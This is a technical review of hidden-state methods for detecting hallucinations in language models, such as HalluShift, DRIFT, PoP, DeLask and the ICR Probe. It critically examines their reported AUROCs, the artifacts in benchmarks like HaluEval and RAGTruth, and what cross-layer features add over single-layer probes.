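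HalluShift reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.91 on four question-answering datasets with OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B. It beat HaloScope, the strongest baseline, in seven of eight comparisons. However, this lead could come from HalluShift's training labels instead of its path features, because HaloScope learns from unlabelled answers and the comparison didn't include an ordinary hidden-state probe trained on the same labels.

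Dasgupta and colleagues also removed groups of features, using Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA:

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein distances | 0.815 |
| Cosine similarities | 0.809 |
| Both | 0.846 |
| Wasserstein distances and token probabilities | 0.885 |
| All three | 0.899 |

The path features clearly carry information by themselves, but the results don't include a test of token probabilities alone, so we can't tell how much the path adds to them. The test set was a quarter of the 817 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.02. With that much error, the choice to compare layers two apart is hard to justify, because its score of 0.899 is not reliably better than the 0.883 from comparing adjacent layers. Comparing layers eight apart gave 0.806, a drop that chance is unlikely to explain.

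A later evaluation by Hussain and Kantarcioglu uses the name "HalluShift" for a much simpler baseline, a single cosine distance between the states at 60% and 85% of the model's depth, with no training and no token probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.31 on HaluBench, a question-answering benchmark. They describe this as near chance, but an AUROC of 0.31 means the score tends to rank answers in the wrong order, and reversing it would give 0.69. Neither figure measures how well the original method would have done.

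### DRIFT

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, DRIFT, keeps the direction of each change as well as its size. They average the hidden states over the answer's tokens at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, which in Llama-3.3-70B means layers 48, 56, 64 and 68. For each of the six pairs of layers, a and b, they record

[h_b - h_a, cosine(h_a, h_b), ‖h_b - h_a‖]

A hidden state in this model has 8,192 numbers, so each pair gives 8,194 features and the six pairs give 49,164. A logistic regression, trained on labelled answers with a penalty on large weights, turns these features into a probability of hallucination. The penalty is important because several of the datasets have only about 400 training examples, fewer than one per hundred features.

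Much of this input is redundant. The change from layer 48 to layer 64 is the change from 48 to 56 plus the change from 56 to 64, so three of the six difference vectors determine the others. Taking differences also gives a linear classifier nothing that it couldn't get from the hidden states themselves. For any weights w,

w·(h_b - h_a) = w·h_b - w·h_a

A linear probe on the four states side by side can therefore reproduce any score that uses only the differences. Including the differences may still change which solution the penalty favours, but a linear probe can compute every feature from the states except the six cosines and six distances. So it's unsurprising that a version of DRIFT using the hidden states without differences performs about as well.

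### PoP

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) combines path measures with the hidden states at every generated token. PoP first normalises each layer's state, then calculates the cosine distance between each pair of adjacent layers, which gives 31 distances in a 32-layer model. A small attention mechanism, running across layers instead of tokens, combines the states into one vector. A classifier takes this vector, the cosine distances, and the change in the vector since the previous token, and outputs a hallucination probability for the token. PoP averages these probabilities and rescales the result to score the answer.

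Badu reports these AUROCs for Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full PoP | 0.755 |
| Transition features only | 0.701 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.689 |
| Static features only | 0.672 |
| Best single layer | 0.668 |
| Layers in shuffled order | 0.583 |

The transition features beat the best single layer by 0.033 and the full detector beats it by 0.087, which at face value is direct evidence for using the path. But 15% of TruthfulQA is only about 123 questions. If each contributed one answer, the standard error is about 0.04, and Badu gives no confidence intervals.

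The detector's score of 0.583 with shuffled layers is oddly low. Shuffling the layers in the same way for every answer would leave the information in the individual states intact, so the detector should still score about 0.67. The lower score suggests that the order changed between answers, or between training and testing. That would scramble the classifier's inputs, so the drop in accuracy would not show that the natural order of the layers is informative.

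Badu leaves the dataset versions, sample counts and labelling procedure to an implementation that the paper doesn't link to. Some of the published details are also inconsistent. The combined vector is the sum of a vector with 64 numbers and one with 4,096, which can't be added without a further step that the paper omits. Badu also states that AUROC falls by less than 3.5 percentage points on other models and datasets, but one of the listed drops is 4.3.

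A bigger problem is that the final score can only lie between 0.47 and 0.75. Its formula is σ(1.24m - 0.12), where m is the average token probability, which lies between 0 and 1, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range 0 to 1. Badu reports that these scores are well calibrated, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) of 0.124. But well-calibrated scores in that range would have a Brier score of at least about 0.17. Either the formula or the results must be wrong, so PoP's figures are weak evidence until someone replicates them.

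### Following the prediction instead

Another way to track change is to apply the logit lens at every layer and record the probability of the token the model eventually outputs. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) takes this approach. When the model recalled a fact correctly, this probability usually started near zero and jumped in the middle-to-late layers. Hallucinated outputs lacked a clear jump, and the output token often already had some probability in early layers. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the probabilities from all layers. They used both the ordinary lens and the Tuned Lens, which trains a separate conversion for each layer to make predictions from early layers more reliable.

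In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) look for layers that reverse the previous layer's change to the predicted distribution. If p_l is the distribution after layer l, the change is Δ_l = p_l - p_(l-1), and the layer's score is the cosine similarity between Δ_l and Δ_(l-1). This again measures the angle between successive updates, but to predictions instead of hidden states.

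For example, suppose three successive layers give Paris 30%, 50% and 40%, and Rome 50%, 30% and 40%. The changes are (0.2, -0.2) and (-0.1, 0.1), and their cosine is -1, a complete reversal of direction. The cosine would still be -1 if the third layer had only lowered Paris from 50% to 49.9%. It would also be -1 if Rome were the right answer and the third layer were correcting an error, because the score measures disagreement between layers and doesn't depend on which layer is right.

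Their method, DeLask, acts on this score during generation. In roughly the second half of the network, it flags any layer whose cosine is below -0.15 and blends its hidden state with the previous one:

new x_l = α x_l + (1 - α) x_(l-1), with α = σ(βc)

Here c is the cosine. Li and colleagues designed α to weaken a layer more when it reverses more strongly. But they set β to only 0.01, which keeps α between 0.497 and 0.500, so in practice DeLask halves the update of every flagged layer.

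DeLask flags layers, not answers, so it has no AUROC to compare with the other detectors. Its main evidence is accuracy with and without the intervention:

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B | With DeLask | Llama-2-7B | With DeLask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, single choice | 39.7% | 41.7% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
| FACTOR-News | 67.5% | 68.6% | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| MMLU | 65.3% | 65.4% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 72.7% | 63.3% | 64.3% |
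| GSM8K | 54.9% | 55.4% | 14.7% | 15.0% |

The gains are small, and for Llama-3-8B the largest is on the dataset that Li and colleagues used to choose the settings. The two-point gain on TruthfulQA for Llama-3-8B amounts to about 17 questions. With other thresholds, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Their test of β suggests that much of this could be noise. Changing β from 0.01 to 0.005 changes α by little more than 0.001, so the two versions of DeLask are almost identical. Yet accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.7% to 40.4%, a drop about two-thirds as large as the headline gain. Nearly all the results improved, which is some evidence of a real effect, but it doesn't show that reversals indicate hallucination. To test that, Li and colleagues would need to compare DeLask with halving the updates of the same number of randomly chosen late layers.

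### Where the measures break

**Rescaling.** The last step in the worked example, from (0, 1) to (0, 2), makes up a third of the path's length but changes only the state's length, which the rescaling before each block removes. If we rescale every state to length 1 before measuring, the winding path's ratio falls from 1.34 to 1.08 and the straight path's rises from 1 to 1.09, making the "straight" path the more winding of the two. Neither version is obviously correct, because a longer state is harder for later updates to turn, so a study needs to report which one it used.

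Some entries of a hidden state can be far larger than the rest. If these entries stay constant between layers, the cosine distance can be small even when the other entries change completely. For example, the cosine distance between (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) is 0.0009, but without the first entry it would be 1. HalluShift's softmax makes this worse because it gives the first entry almost all the weight in both states, so the two distributions become almost identical.

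Jiang and colleagues argue that distances between raw hidden states mostly reflect this kind of numerical noise. They replace the length ‖v‖ with ‖W_U v‖, which weights each direction by its effect on the model's token scores. They measure the path from token to token in the last layer, where the model normally applies W_U. Applying W_U to earlier layers would have the same problem as the logit lens.

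**Averaging over tokens.** Chain-of-embedding and DRIFT average the tokens' states before measuring the change, while HalluShift measures each token's change and then averages. If one token's state moves by (1, 0) and another's by (-1, 0), the average state doesn't move, though each token's state moved a distance of 1. Averaging over a longer answer cancels more of this movement, so a path measure may partly reflect the length of the answer.

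The mix of tokens also affects straightness. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) found in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* that a language model's hidden-state paths were straighter at the ends of sentences. An answer in several short sentences could therefore look straighter than the same content in one long sentence, whether or not the answer is true.

**Depth.** Path measures also change with the number of layers. If updates were independent and equally long, the length ratio would be about √L, or 5.7 for 32 layers and 8.9 for 80. Mag divides this ratio by L, so it would fall from 0.18 to 0.11. A threshold from one model therefore needs to be checked before it is used on another. DRIFT chooses layers by their fractional depth, which makes their positions comparable across models, but a tenth of the network is eight layers in an 80-layer model and about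 three in a 32-layer one.

Trained classifiers are more strictly limited because their inputs must have a fixed size. Badu reports a "zero-shot" AUROC of 0.738 for PoP on Qwen2.5-7B, apparently using the detector trained on Llama-3-8B. But Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, while Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584. The same classifier can't accept inputs from both models, and Badu doesn't explain how PoP was adapted.

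## Benchmark artifacts and what remains without them

Path detectors like the ICR Probe are hard to judge from AUROC alone, because the score also depends on where the test answers came from. If the wrong answers differ in style from the right ones, a detector can score well by recognising the style. On HaluEval, a program given only the text of the answers reaches an AUROC of 0.98. Scores can drop a lot when the tested model writes its own answers, but single-layer probes usually remain well above chance. The main exception is a near-chance result on RAGTruth, which probably reflects how the researchers ran the test.

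### Recognising wording instead of errors

Many benchmarks include both right and wrong answers that are already written. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's 35,000 hallucinated samples, and HaluBench's creators used a similar procedure. Suppose a dataset's right answer to a question about Australia's capital is "Canberra" and its invented one is "The capital of Australia is the city of Sydney." A classifier that flags full sentences would label both answers correctly without using any information about Australia.

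A probe can use the same shortcut because hidden states also encode the length and style of the text. This problem depends on who wrote the answer, though researchers often blame teacher-forcing. A model's hidden states for its own answer are the same whether it generates the answer or is given it as input, but its hidden states for ChatGPT's answer come from text that it might never have generated.

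In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested how much of the field's reported progress comes from such shortcuts. They ran 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, but only four methods on the other 11 models, with two of the datasets. They didn't test the ICR Probe. As a control, they used TxTemb, which measures text similarity and doesn't use the model's activations. The table gives AUROC for the control and three of the methods.

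| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxTemb (text only) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | not run | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval is high, but the control scored 0.98. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports a state-of-the-art AUROC of about 0.985 on HaluEval with two other models, which calls for the same caution because text alone did about as well in *PARALLAX*.

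The results on HaluBench are more encouraging, since both probes beat the text-only control by about 0.14. However, the control's advantage over chance is still about two-thirds of DRIFT's.

SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on HaluEval is strange, because it trains on labelled answers and the hidden state it reads should contain much of the information that lets TxTemb score 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that five other methods with near-chance scores fail on HaluEval rather than exploit the wording, but they rate SAPLMA as one of the few reliable probes. *MultiHaluDet* reports higher scores of 0.80 to 0.94 for SAPLMA and similar probes across HaluEval and TriviaQA, and Zhang and colleagues report 0.72 to 0.81 for SAPLMA on HaluEval. An implementation problem in *PARALLAX*, such as reading the wrong token, could explain the difference.

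### When the model writes its own answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the HaluEval test with answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, which leaves about a quarter of its advantage over chance.

They attribute the drop to the wording artifact. That is probably the main reason, but the new test differs in other ways. ChatGPT invented wrong answers on purpose, while a model's own errors may be subtler and harder to detect. New answers also need new labels, and any labeling mistakes would lower the score further.

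DRIFT also transfers poorly between datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on each of the six datasets in turn and tested it on the other five. The 30 AUROCs average 0.50, which is chance, and range from 0.307 (trained on RAGTruth, tested on HaluBench) to 0.725 (trained on HaluEval, tested on HaluBench). The ICR Probe transferred much better in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but all four of their datasets contain question answering.

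In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results, DRIFT averages about 0.50 when transferred between datasets, whether the datasets contain the same kind of answers (prewritten or self-generated) or different kinds. This doesn't support their claim that DRIFT transfers well within a kind and collapses between kinds. The HaluEval-to-HaluBench example doesn't support it either, since they classify HaluEval's answers as prewritten and HaluBench's as self-generated.

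### Problems in PARALLAX's own figures

*PARALLAX* gives different scores for what should be the same detector, model and dataset. The table compares its main results for DRIFT with its checks on high scores and with the results of the transfer experiment where the training and test datasets match.

| Dataset | Main results | Checks on high scores | Transfer experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
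| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | | 0.60 |
| Legal | 0.53 | | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth | 0.47 | | 0.44 |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The 0.64 for HaluEval could come from self-generated answers, since it is close to 0.62, but this wouldn't explain the other gaps. The control's MedHallu score also varies, from 0.71 in the main results to about 0.975 implied by the checks on high scores.

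Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method has an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they treat 0.57 as the ceiling for self-generated answers. But their main results give activation variance, one of their own methods, an AUROC of 0.78 there, which contradicts both claims if it is correct. Activation variance would still be hard to use without labels, because its AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA means that its relationship to hallucination is reversed on that dataset.

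They also classify TruthfulQA inconsistently, marking it as teacher-forced in the transfer experiment but as a live-generation dataset elsewhere. The sample size suggests that the answers were prewritten, since the 1,634 examples are exactly twice TruthfulQA's 817 questions, as if each question came with one true and one false answer. They also count DRIFT's result on TruthfulQA as real internal signal, although it beats the text-only control by only 0.04 and their own rule requires a margin of at least 0.05 to treat a result as free of the artifact.

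HaluBench probably doesn't test self-generated answers either, since the benchmark supplies the wrong answers. DRIFT's AUROC on it ranges from 0.774 to 0.915 across the 12 models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The AUROC depends little on model size, which would make sense if every model were given the same text.

None of the 12 tested models wrote the original answers in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu must therefore have either used answers by other models, which isn't live generation, or generated new ones, which the original human labels don't describe.

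### The dispute over RAGTruth

RAGTruth matters because its errors are natural. Niu and colleagues asked the six models to answer questions, describe businesses and summarise news from supplied documents. Human annotators marked every unsupported passage in the 17,790 responses. For example, one response gives weeks 20 to 32 as the best time for ultrasound pictures, while the source gives weeks 24 to 30. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and they agreed on whether it contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases.

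Hussain and Kantarcioglu's near-chance results conflict sharply with those of Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*. Their detector uses a separate "observer" model, which reads the documents, the question and the finished response but writes nothing. It then:

1. takes the hidden states of the response's tokens at one middle layer and averages them;
2. compresses the average to 512 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most;
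3. applies a logistic regression trained on RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses.

On the 2,700 test responses, AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Asking the same observers directly whether a response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73, though the researchers tried only one untuned prompt.

*OpenHalDet* adds a third result. Its four tested models wrote their own responses to RAGTruth's prompts, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them.

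| Study | Who wrote the responses | Training responses | Single-layer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Unclear | 400 | 0.46 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Six other models | 15,090 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| *OpenHalDet* | The model being read | 60% of its sample | 0.70 to 0.78 |

The amount of training data could explain the gap, since a probe with thousands of inputs can easily memorise 400 responses. Rathmayr and colleagues saw memorisation even with 15,090 responses. Without compression, and with the default penalty on large weights, AUROC reached 0.9995 on one observer's training data, while the four observers scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on test data. Compression raised the test scores by 0.03 to 0.10, and tuning the penalty worked about as well. But training size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench with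 about 400 examples.

The split probably isn't responsible. Rathmayr and colleagues retrained their probe without one writer's responses and tested it on that writer. They also ran a version in which no test prompt appeared in training. In both controls, an unfamiliar writer lowered performance by no more than about 0.02.

Reading position could matter far more. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that on RAGTruth there is no answer text for the detector to exploit. If their probes saw only the prompt, near-chance performance is what we would expect. Rathmayr and colleagues compared positions in a separate cross-validation on 5,000 training responses:

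| Hidden state used | AUROC across four observers |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.522 to 0.524 |
| Second-last token of the response | 0.632 to 0.703 |
| Average over the response, final layer | 0.668 to 0.736 |
| Average over the response, chosen middle layer | 0.733 to 0.803 |

However, DRIFT is supposed to average over the answer's tokens, so this explanation requires the RAGTruth test to have departed from the published method.

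The other strong candidate is mismatched labels. If the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B write new responses but kept RAGTruth's labels, those labels would describe the original responses instead of the new ones. A detector could then do well only by recognising prompts that tend to produce errors.

Telling these explanations apart would require Hussain and Kantarcioglu's data. In the meantime, *OpenHalDet* gives better evidence on self-generated responses, and its single-layer probes are clearly above chance. Sun and colleagues report similar figures for SAPLMA on RAGTruth, 0.70 to 0.80. The 0.57 "ceiling" is therefore probably not a property of the dataset.

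### How much of 0.89 is a shortcut?

Response length is one confound in the *Grounding Probes* result, because longer responses have more room for errors. Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664 on RAGTruth. When they compared only responses of similar length, the 14-billion-parameter observer's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance.

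A bigger problem is that the six models that wrote the responses hallucinate at very different rates. In the test set, 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contain hallucinations, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's. A detector that recognised which model wrote a response and used that model's hallucination rate as its score would have an AUROC of about 0.72 without checking any claims. Recognising the task would work about as well, because hallucination rates range from 17.8% to 64.3% across the three tasks.

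Comparing only responses by the same writer gives a fairer figure. The best observer's AUROC then averages 0.857 over the six writers, ranging from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama-2-13B. This removes the writer shortcut but not the task shortcut, since each writer did all three tasks. Comparing only responses to the same task gives an average of 0.859. Neither comparison holds both writer and task constant, so the probe's real ability to judge support may be somewhat lower than these figures suggest.

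Rathmayr and colleagues also tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval without further training. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. They take the question-answering result as evidence that the probes learned more than one dataset's annotation rules. This evidence is weak because longer answers in RAGTruth's question-answering task are more often hallucinated, and length alone gives an AUROC of 0.712. A probe that learned to use length would also do well on HaluEval if ChatGPT's invented answers tend to be longer than the correct ones.

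None of this measures whether a model can recognise its own errors, because the observers, like Singh and colleagues' reading models, process text written by other models. *CORTEX* (2026) treats every RAGTruth response as the output of a closed model, whichever model wrote it. Testing this ability requires pairing each response with the model that wrote it, which is possible for the four open models in RAGTruth. *LUMINA* (2025) also adds a test set of labelled responses written by Llama-3-8B.

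### Prompts and automated labels

Prompts can also reveal the label. The HalluRAG dataset, which *CORTEX* also uses, contains some responses written from relevant documents and others from irrelevant ones. If models hallucinate more with irrelevant documents, a detector can succeed by detecting the mismatch between document and question. *LUMINA* avoids part of this problem by using only the answerable questions.

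A detector may be able to predict errors even from the question alone. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that detectors partly learn which questions tend to produce errors, and that this doesn't generalise to new domains. For example, a probe might learn that the model does badly on questions about minor sports results. That would help it predict errors on similar questions, but it wouldn't show that the probe can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

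A probe trained with one template or numerical precision may fail with another. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained and tested at different precisions during development, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

Labels are another source of error. Many studies label answers automatically with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues compared ROUGE with human judgements in *The Illusion of Progress*. ROUGE caught most hallucinations but also flagged many correct answers as hallucinations, and some detectors' performance fell by up to 45.9% when scored against labels closer to human judgement.

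ROUGE can mislabel a correct answer as hallucinated when the reference is short. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the answer's six words matches, so a ROUGE score that balances precision and recall would be 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.3, the answer counts as hallucinated, and a detector that flags long answers is scored as correct for flagging it.

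Language-model judges avoid this mistake but make others. Human labels depend on the annotation rules. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues counted unsupported details as hallucinations even when they might be true, so a detector of false statements would lose points for not flagging true additions. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* compared existing benchmarks with a list of desirable properties and found that none had all of them.

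### Does the HaluEval problem affect the ICR Probe?

The answer depends on where the HaluEval answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments came from, which their paper doesn't make clear. They mention annotated hallucination datasets, which suggests that they used HaluEval's prewritten answers. But their pseudocode takes a "generated answer" as input without specifying which model generated it. It then runs the model over the question and answer together, which works for both prewritten and newly generated answers.

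The published token examples end with a space and a line break, which suggests that the models wrote their own answers. Both are common in model output but would be odd in a curated answer list.

The performance of semantic entropy is a stronger clue that the labels describe whether the model's own answers were correct. Semantic entropy is computed from newly sampled answers, so it depends on the question and not on the particular answer being judged. HaluEval provides a right and a wrong answer for each question. If Zhang and colleagues had used those, semantic entropy would have been the same for both answers and should have performed at chance, about 0.5. They report 0.746 to 0.785 on HaluEval, which makes sense if they labeled the model's own answers instead.

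This evidence is indirect, and checking the released code could confirm it. If the models did write the answers, the wording artifact doesn't apply, but the labels must have come from comparing those answers with reference answers, a step the paper doesn't describe.

If the answers were prewritten, the artifact could affect all of the ICR Probe's HaluEval results, including transfer to and from that dataset. It could also affect the comparison between the best single layer's ICR score and the full detector, which is the most direct evidence that the extra layers help.

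Leaving out HaluEval barely changes the ICR Probe's average lead over SAPLMA across the three main models, which falls from 0.025 to 0.023. SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA don't include answers invented by ChatGPT, so this artifact can't explain the results there. The labels on SQuAD are a bigger concern, because most of the lead comes from that dataset and an automatic comparison with its short reference answers could easily mislabel longer correct answers.

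## What cross-layer features add to a single-layer probe

The ICR Probe beat SAPLMA by an average of 0.025 AUROC in its original tests. Independent tests give little evidence that such gains come from changes between layers. Giving a probe the hidden states of several layers sometimes improves on using one layer, usually by 0.02 or less, but replacing those states with their differences brings no further gain. The ICR Probe did very badly in one independent benchmark and very well in another, and both results have problems.

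### What the algebra rules out

As the discussion of DRIFT showed, a linear probe on concatenated hidden states (the states of several layers placed side by side) can reproduce any linear score based on their differences. The reverse isn't true. Any linear score built from differences has the form

v_1·h_1 + v_2·h_2 + ... + v_k·h_k, with v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_k = 0

A probe on the differences between layers is equivalent to a probe on the concatenated states restricted to weights that sum to zero across layers, so it can't detect anything that all the layers share. For example, suppose each state is a single number, which goes from 1 at one layer to 2 at the next for correct answers and from 4 to 5 for hallucinated ones. A probe on either layer separates the two groups perfectly, but the difference is 1 in both groups, so a probe on differences does no better than chance.

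Adding the original token vector x_0 to the inputs removes this limitation. Each hidden state is the sum of x_0 and the updates up to that layer, x_l = x_0 + u_1 + ... + u_l, and each update is the difference between two consecutive hidden states. A linear probe on x_0 and all the updates can therefore compute the same scores as one on x_0 and all the hidden states.

This argument doesn't apply to nonlinear cross-layer features, such as lengths and cosines. Suppose a layer's update is 2 or -2 for hallucinated answers and 1 or -1 for correct ones, with both signs equally common. The length of the update separates the groups perfectly, but a linear probe on the update has an AUROC of 0.5. The ICR score also uses attention scores and the hidden states of other tokens, which a probe on one token's states doesn't receive. Separate attention and MLP outputs are new inputs too, because the states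 before and after a layer give only their sum.

Differences can also help in practice by making a useful pattern easier to learn. Suppose one entry of the residual stream has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two layers, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. The difference between layers then has a standard deviation of only 0.14. If that difference predicts hallucination, a probe on the two states needs weights of about 7 and -7 to scale it to a standard deviation of 1. A probe on the rescaled difference needs a weight of 1. A penalty on squared weights would be about 100 times larger for the first probe, so training with that penalty might miss the pattern.

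Having fewer inputs may also help. The ICR Probe has one input per layer, so it is much less able to memorise its training answers than a probe with 4,096 inputs. The most direct way to test whether any of this improves detection is to compare probes trained on differences between layers with probes trained on the hidden states those differences came from.

### DRIFT against the states it subtracts

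Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran this test on 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared DRIFT, which uses differences, cosines and distances between layers, with a probe on the concatenated states. They also included a version of SAPLMA that fits a logistic regression to the last token's state at a layer they chose by cross-validation. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 12 models.

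| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Concatenated states | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA, one layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |

On TruthfulQA, the concatenated states beat DRIFT on all 12 models, by between 0.004 and 0.146. The comparisons aren't independent, because every model processed the same questions, but the result doesn't depend on one unusual model. On HaluBench, the two detectors were never more than 0.016 apart. Subtracting the states therefore lost useful information on TruthfulQA but made almost no difference on HaluBench.

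The number of layers doesn't explain DRIFT's lower score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say in one place that the concatenated version uses the same four layers as DRIFT, and in another that it uses only three of them. If it used three, it matched or beat DRIFT with half as many inputs.

The concatenated states also score slightly higher than SAPLMA, by 0.012 on TruthfulQA and 0.005 on HaluBench. Most of the TruthfulQA lead comes from Qwen3-32B, where the concatenated states scored 0.817 and SAPLMA 0.706. Without this model, the average lead on TruthfulQA falls to 0.003. The first attempt to record Qwen3-32B's hidden states produced invalid numbers, so the researchers repeated it at higher precision. They confirm that DRIFT's score comes from the second attempt but don't say which attempt the other two detectors' scores come from.

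Both datasets probably use prewritten answers, so the absolute scores may overstate how well these detectors would work on a model's own errors. The comparison between detectors is more trustworthy, since all three could use the same clues in the text.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also compared four layers with one, using Llama-3.3-70B:

| Layer (of 80) | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.611 | 0.741 |
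| 32 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| 48 | 0.694 | 0.862 |
| 56 | 0.709 | 0.882 |
| 64 | 0.718 | 0.895 |
| 68 | 0.711 | 0.898 |
| 48, 56, 64 and 68 together | 0.729 | 0.915 |

Combining the four layers scored 0.011 higher than the best single layer on TruthfulQA and 0.017 higher on HaluBench. The 95% confidence intervals for the combined scores extend about 0.025 either way, so both gains are small compared with the sampling error. The gains reportedly held across ten random seeds, so a lucky training run is less likely to explain them, but every seed used the same examples.

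The choice of token seems to matter more than the number of layers. On the same model and dataset, SAPLMA scored 0.751 using one layer, higher than DRIFT scored using four. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that SAPLMA used layer 56, where their single-layer probe scored 0.709. The most obvious difference is that SAPLMA uses the answer's last token, while their probe averages over all the answer's tokens. If that explains the gap, using the last token added 0.042, while using four layers instead of the best single layer added only 0.011.

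### The ICR Probe in OpenHalDet

*OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. Each of the four main models wrote its own answers, and every detector scored the same ones. The ICR Probe did much worse than SAPLMA:

| Model | ICR Probe, question answering | SAPLMA, question answering | ICR Probe, all 17 | SAPLMA, all 17 |
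|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.607 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.579 | 0.760 | 0.587 | 0.745 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.606 | 0.809 | 0.587 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.603 | 0.740 | 0.593 | 0.733 |

SAPLMA was ahead in 62 of the 68 combinations of model and dataset. On seven other datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA averaged 0.757 and the ICR Probe averaged 0.581.

Some of the ICR Probe's scores are probably no better than chance. The benchmark uses a rule to decide whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. None of its published AUROCs is below 0.5, so the rule seems to reverse the direction whenever the AUROC would otherwise fall below 0.5. This inflates the AUROCs of useless detectors, especially on small test sets. On the 33 test answers from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.59 after this reversal. The ICR Probe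 scored 0.583 there for Llama-3.2-3B. On TriviaQA, which has 1,964 test answers, the reversal would add only about 0.01, so the probe's 0.616 for the same model reflects a real but weak signal.

Comparing these results with the original ones helps show whether this is a failed replication. The two studies used four of the same datasets and tested closely related models, Llama-3-8B in the original and Llama-3.1-8B in *OpenHalDet*.

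| Detector and study | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe, original | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.798 | 0.733 |
| ICR Probe, *OpenHalDet* | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.583 | 0.629 |
| SAPLMA, original | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| SAPLMA, *OpenHalDet* | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.717 | 0.917 |

The ICR Probe's average fell by 0.16 and SAPLMA's rose by 0.10. A difference in how hard the answers were to classify can't easily explain these opposite changes, because it would normally move both scores in the same direction.

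SAPLMA may have had an extra advantage on SQuAD. *OpenHalDet* uses SQuAD v2, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Any answer a model gives to one of these is wrong, so a probe can do well by recognising unanswerable questions. TriviaQA doesn't have this shortcut, and SAPLMA's score still rose by 0.15 there.

The ICR Probe's implementation also changed in several ways:

| | Original | *OpenHalDet* |
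|---|---|---|
| Input | Average ICR score for each layer | A stored "internal-conflict" vector |
| Hidden layers in the classifier | 128, 64 and 32 units | 256 and 128 units |
| Rescaling inside the classifier | Batch normalisation | None described |
| Passes through the training data | 50 | 15 |
| Training answers per dataset | 8,000 | From about 100 to 5,900 |

The network's size probably matters little, but the shorter training could matter more, particularly without rescaling. ICR scores are small, and the gap between hallucinated and correct answers may be even smaller, so the network might need many training steps to learn from it. On TriviaQA, the network in *OpenHalDet* processed about 88,000 examples during training, counting repeats, compared with 400,000 in the original study.

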